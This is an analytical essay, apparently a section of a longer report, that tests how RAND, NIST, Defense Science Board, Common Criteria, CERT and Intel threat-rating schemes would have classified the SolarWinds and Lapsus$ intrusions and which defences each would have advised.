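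Lapsus$ had eight to ten members, close to the ten people in RAND's definition of OC3. However, RAND means ten experienced professionals who spend months on one target, and Lapsus$ moved on quickly. The review board thought that someone with little skill could start an attack with purchased passwords for a few thousand dollars, which is within OC2's limit of $10,000. If an employee really received $20,000 a week, the first week would cost twice that limit. The review board also heard of phone shop staff who did similar work for $500 to $1,000. Any such employee is an insider, so that part of the operation belongs in OC3 regardless of the price.

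### NIST's scores

Capability is the easiest of NIST's three scores to assign for SolarWinds, and intent is harder. Theft of particular information counts as Moderate, but High also covers attackers who keep a hidden presence so that they can disrupt a mission later. Investigators saw espionage, but the same access could have been used for sabotage, so an assessor could defend either score.

The targeting score depends on whose risk the assessor is estimating. The attackers pursued some agencies through a supplier, which fits the top step of NIST's scale. Most of the other organisations that installed the update had the same malicious code on their machines but would score 0, because the attackers had no interest in them.

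Under NIST's definitions, the capability score for Lapsus$ depends partly on the results of its attacks. A Moderate rating means an attacker is capable of several successful attacks, and Lapsus$ plainly was by 2022. An assessor in mid-2021 who knew only that the group was a few young people with purchased passwords might have chosen Low.

Lapsus$ also rates Low for intent if NIST's scale is read literally. That level describes attackers who want to steal information or disrupt computers and do not care whether anyone notices, and Lapsus$ announced its thefts. The destruction at the Brazilian ministry would instead rate Very High, because it crippled a core function from inside. The same group therefore scores 2 or 10 depending on the victim.

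Its targeting score depends on how much weight the assessor gives to persistence. Members studied their victims' staff, suppliers and procedures, which suggests a score of High. But they also let followers vote on targets and rarely pursued their demands for payment, which suggests Moderate.

### Types and names

SolarWinds is easy to place in typologies of motive once the attacker is known. Lapsus$ is classified differently from one typology to another because its motives were mixed. The group said it wanted only profit, but researchers also saw signs of political anger and a desire for fame and amusement. Chats suggested that some members strongly opposed Brazil's pandemic policies. The review board could not determine whether the motives varied because different members wanted different things or because individuals ran their own attacks under the group's name.

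Hacker typologies describe people, so applying them to a group means choosing a typical member. Rogers's cyber-punk, who has some skill and wants attention and sometimes money, fits what is public about Lapsus$. His "information warrior" fits the Russian operators less well, because Rogers gives that type a patriotic motive and an intelligence officer may just be doing a job.

In Intel's library, the Data Miner gathers information from outside, as the Russian service did, but the profile does not suggest a state agency. The Government Spy works for a government but is a trusted insider, and the Government Cyberwarrior wants to cause disruption, so neither fits well. Lapsus$'s public boasting fits the Sensationalist, who will use any method to get attention, and its extortion fits the Mobster.

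The security firms' names are the least doubtful entries, but the firms settled on them late. Mandiant first called the SolarWinds attackers UNC2452 and didn't merge that cluster into APT29 until April 2022. Lapsus$ chose its own name. Microsoft first tracked it as DEV-0537 and later gave it a "Tempest" name, which marks a group as financially motivated, although the review board's experts disagreed about Lapsus$'s motive.

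### Attack potential and insiders

A Common Criteria laboratory scores an attack on a defined product, so it could score one step of an intrusion but could not give either event a single number. The review board received one estimate that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages staff accounts. If a proficient attacker used a public exploit and ordinary equipment to break into an unpatched copy in under a day, the attack would score 3 points for expertise and at most 1 for access. A product that could be attacked this easily would fail at every level, but a patched copy would not have the flaw.

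The Common Criteria attack score would leave out much of what Lapsus$ did, because deceiving a help desk requires no flaw in the product. SolarWinds' customers received copies of Orion that already contained the malicious code, so for them the relevant part of Common Criteria is the inspection of the developer's site, which produces no attack score.

CERT's classes describe the insiders whom Lapsus$ paid or deceived, but not Lapsus$ itself. A phone company employee who moves a customer's number to an attacker's phone for cash resembles CERT's fraudsters. A help desk worker who is tricked by a phone call into doing the same fits CERT's class for unintentional harm.

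### Low skill and large results

Robert Joyce, who served on the review board, was surprised by how cheap and familiar the techniques were. He writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (Joyce, 2023) that they worked against some of the world's best-defended companies. RAND cites the theft of Microsoft's source code as one of several severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

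Part of the explanation is that the scales measure the wrong skill. Lapsus$ and similar groups could deceive people in several languages and understood how their victims' businesses worked. The Defense Science Board's tiers are based on the ability to find flaws and write exploits, so these skills don't raise a group's tier. The attackers could also buy passwords and access that they lacked the skill to obtain themselves. RAND's scores account for deception better, giving a one-person OC2 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of tricking an employee at a poorly defended company.

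The victims' choices also mattered. The attackers could get around weak forms of multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024). An attempt on the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff failed because those accounts had extra protection.

The size of the results depends on the measure. Lapsus$ got into many famous companies, but the FBI knew of no ransom payments, although other experts said that some victims did pay. Its wish for attention also limited how much data it took. In at least one case, it boasted about its access while it was still copying files, and the company cut it off. The Russian service kept quiet and had far longer to collect what it wanted.

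### Rating the actor or the operation

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, the group it blames for SolarWinds, had read some of its executives' email. The intruders had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. The group keeps its high rank under the Defense Science Board's tiers because they rank attackers. A rating based only on how it got in would put the group near the bottom, beside Lapsus$.

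RAND's scale separates the two operations only if the analyst knows how many people and how much time and money went into each. A defender can therefore use the actor's rank to judge what attacks might come, but needs evidence from the intrusion to decide what to fix today.

Lapsus$ is hard to identify as a single actor because its membership overlapped with other groups, and the review board could not rule out that some members had joined new groups or changed the name. Rating each operation instead of the actor avoids that problem. An intrusion that used a purchased password can be OC2 and one that relied on paying an employee for access can be OC3, even if the same teenager organised both.

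### What the schemes would have advised beforehand

The Defense Science Board expected prevention to fail against Tiers V and VI and relied on deterrence and intelligence about foreign programmes. That was realistic advice for a federal agency that used Orion, but it gave the agency's network staff little to do. An agency that followed the advice for the lower tiers, to keep software up to date, would have installed the tampered code sooner. Prompt updates were still the right policy, because known flaws are a much more common danger than tampered updates.

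The same routine maintenance would have helped against Lapsus$. The review board found that basic security hygiene was a major factor in whether companies repelled the attacks, and that expensive security products could not replace it. But a company could have patched every machine and still let the attackers in through its help desk.

NIST's targeting scale mentions suppliers, so an agency that used it in 2019 had a reason to ask which of its suppliers a spy might use, although it would have needed luck to pick Orion from hundreds of products. A technology company that relied on the low intent score would have been worse off, because the score made an attacker like Lapsus$ look unimportant.

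Federal agencies already expected Russian spies, so a list of government attacker types would have given them no new warning. SolarWinds had less reason to expect them, because it was valuable to spies for its customers' trust rather than its own secrets. A company planning for criminal extortion would have needed more than backups, because Lapsus$ published what it stole.

Hacker typologies are more useful to the police. A researcher told the review board that one Lapsus$ member was posting about breaking into networks at age 11 or 12. Britain and the Netherlands have programmes that steer such children towards legal work, but the review board found none in the United States. Nobody can know whether such a programme would have changed this member's course. The evidence on the effect of arrests is mixed. Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" five days after the London arrests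 were reported, but the FBI last observed the group in September 2022 and thinks the arrests probably explain its decline.

Intel's method would have led assessors to list deception of employees as a likely technique and to require a second proof of identity. Many companies already required one, but they sent codes by text message, which attackers intercepted, or let staff approve a login with a tap, so attackers sent requests until someone approved one. Assessors could use the archetype to choose the right kind of defence, but not to determine how strong it must be.

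Naming the group could not have helped its first victims. Microsoft published an account of DEV-0537's methods in March 2022, and companies could use it from then on, whether or not the group had a name. CERT's work would have suggested limiting what any one support worker can change, which helps whether the worker is bribed or deceived.

RAND's levels are the most specific, but they were not available at the time. At SL2, RAND asks for sensitive work to be protected with hardware security keys, which the review board found held up best. RAND notes that SL3's measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees. These measures fit Lapsus$ well, but RAND already knew about the group when it chose them. SolarWinds is a harder test. At SL1, RAND asks a developer to check that software is reputable before using it. Orion, which much of the federal government relied on,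 would have passed that check.
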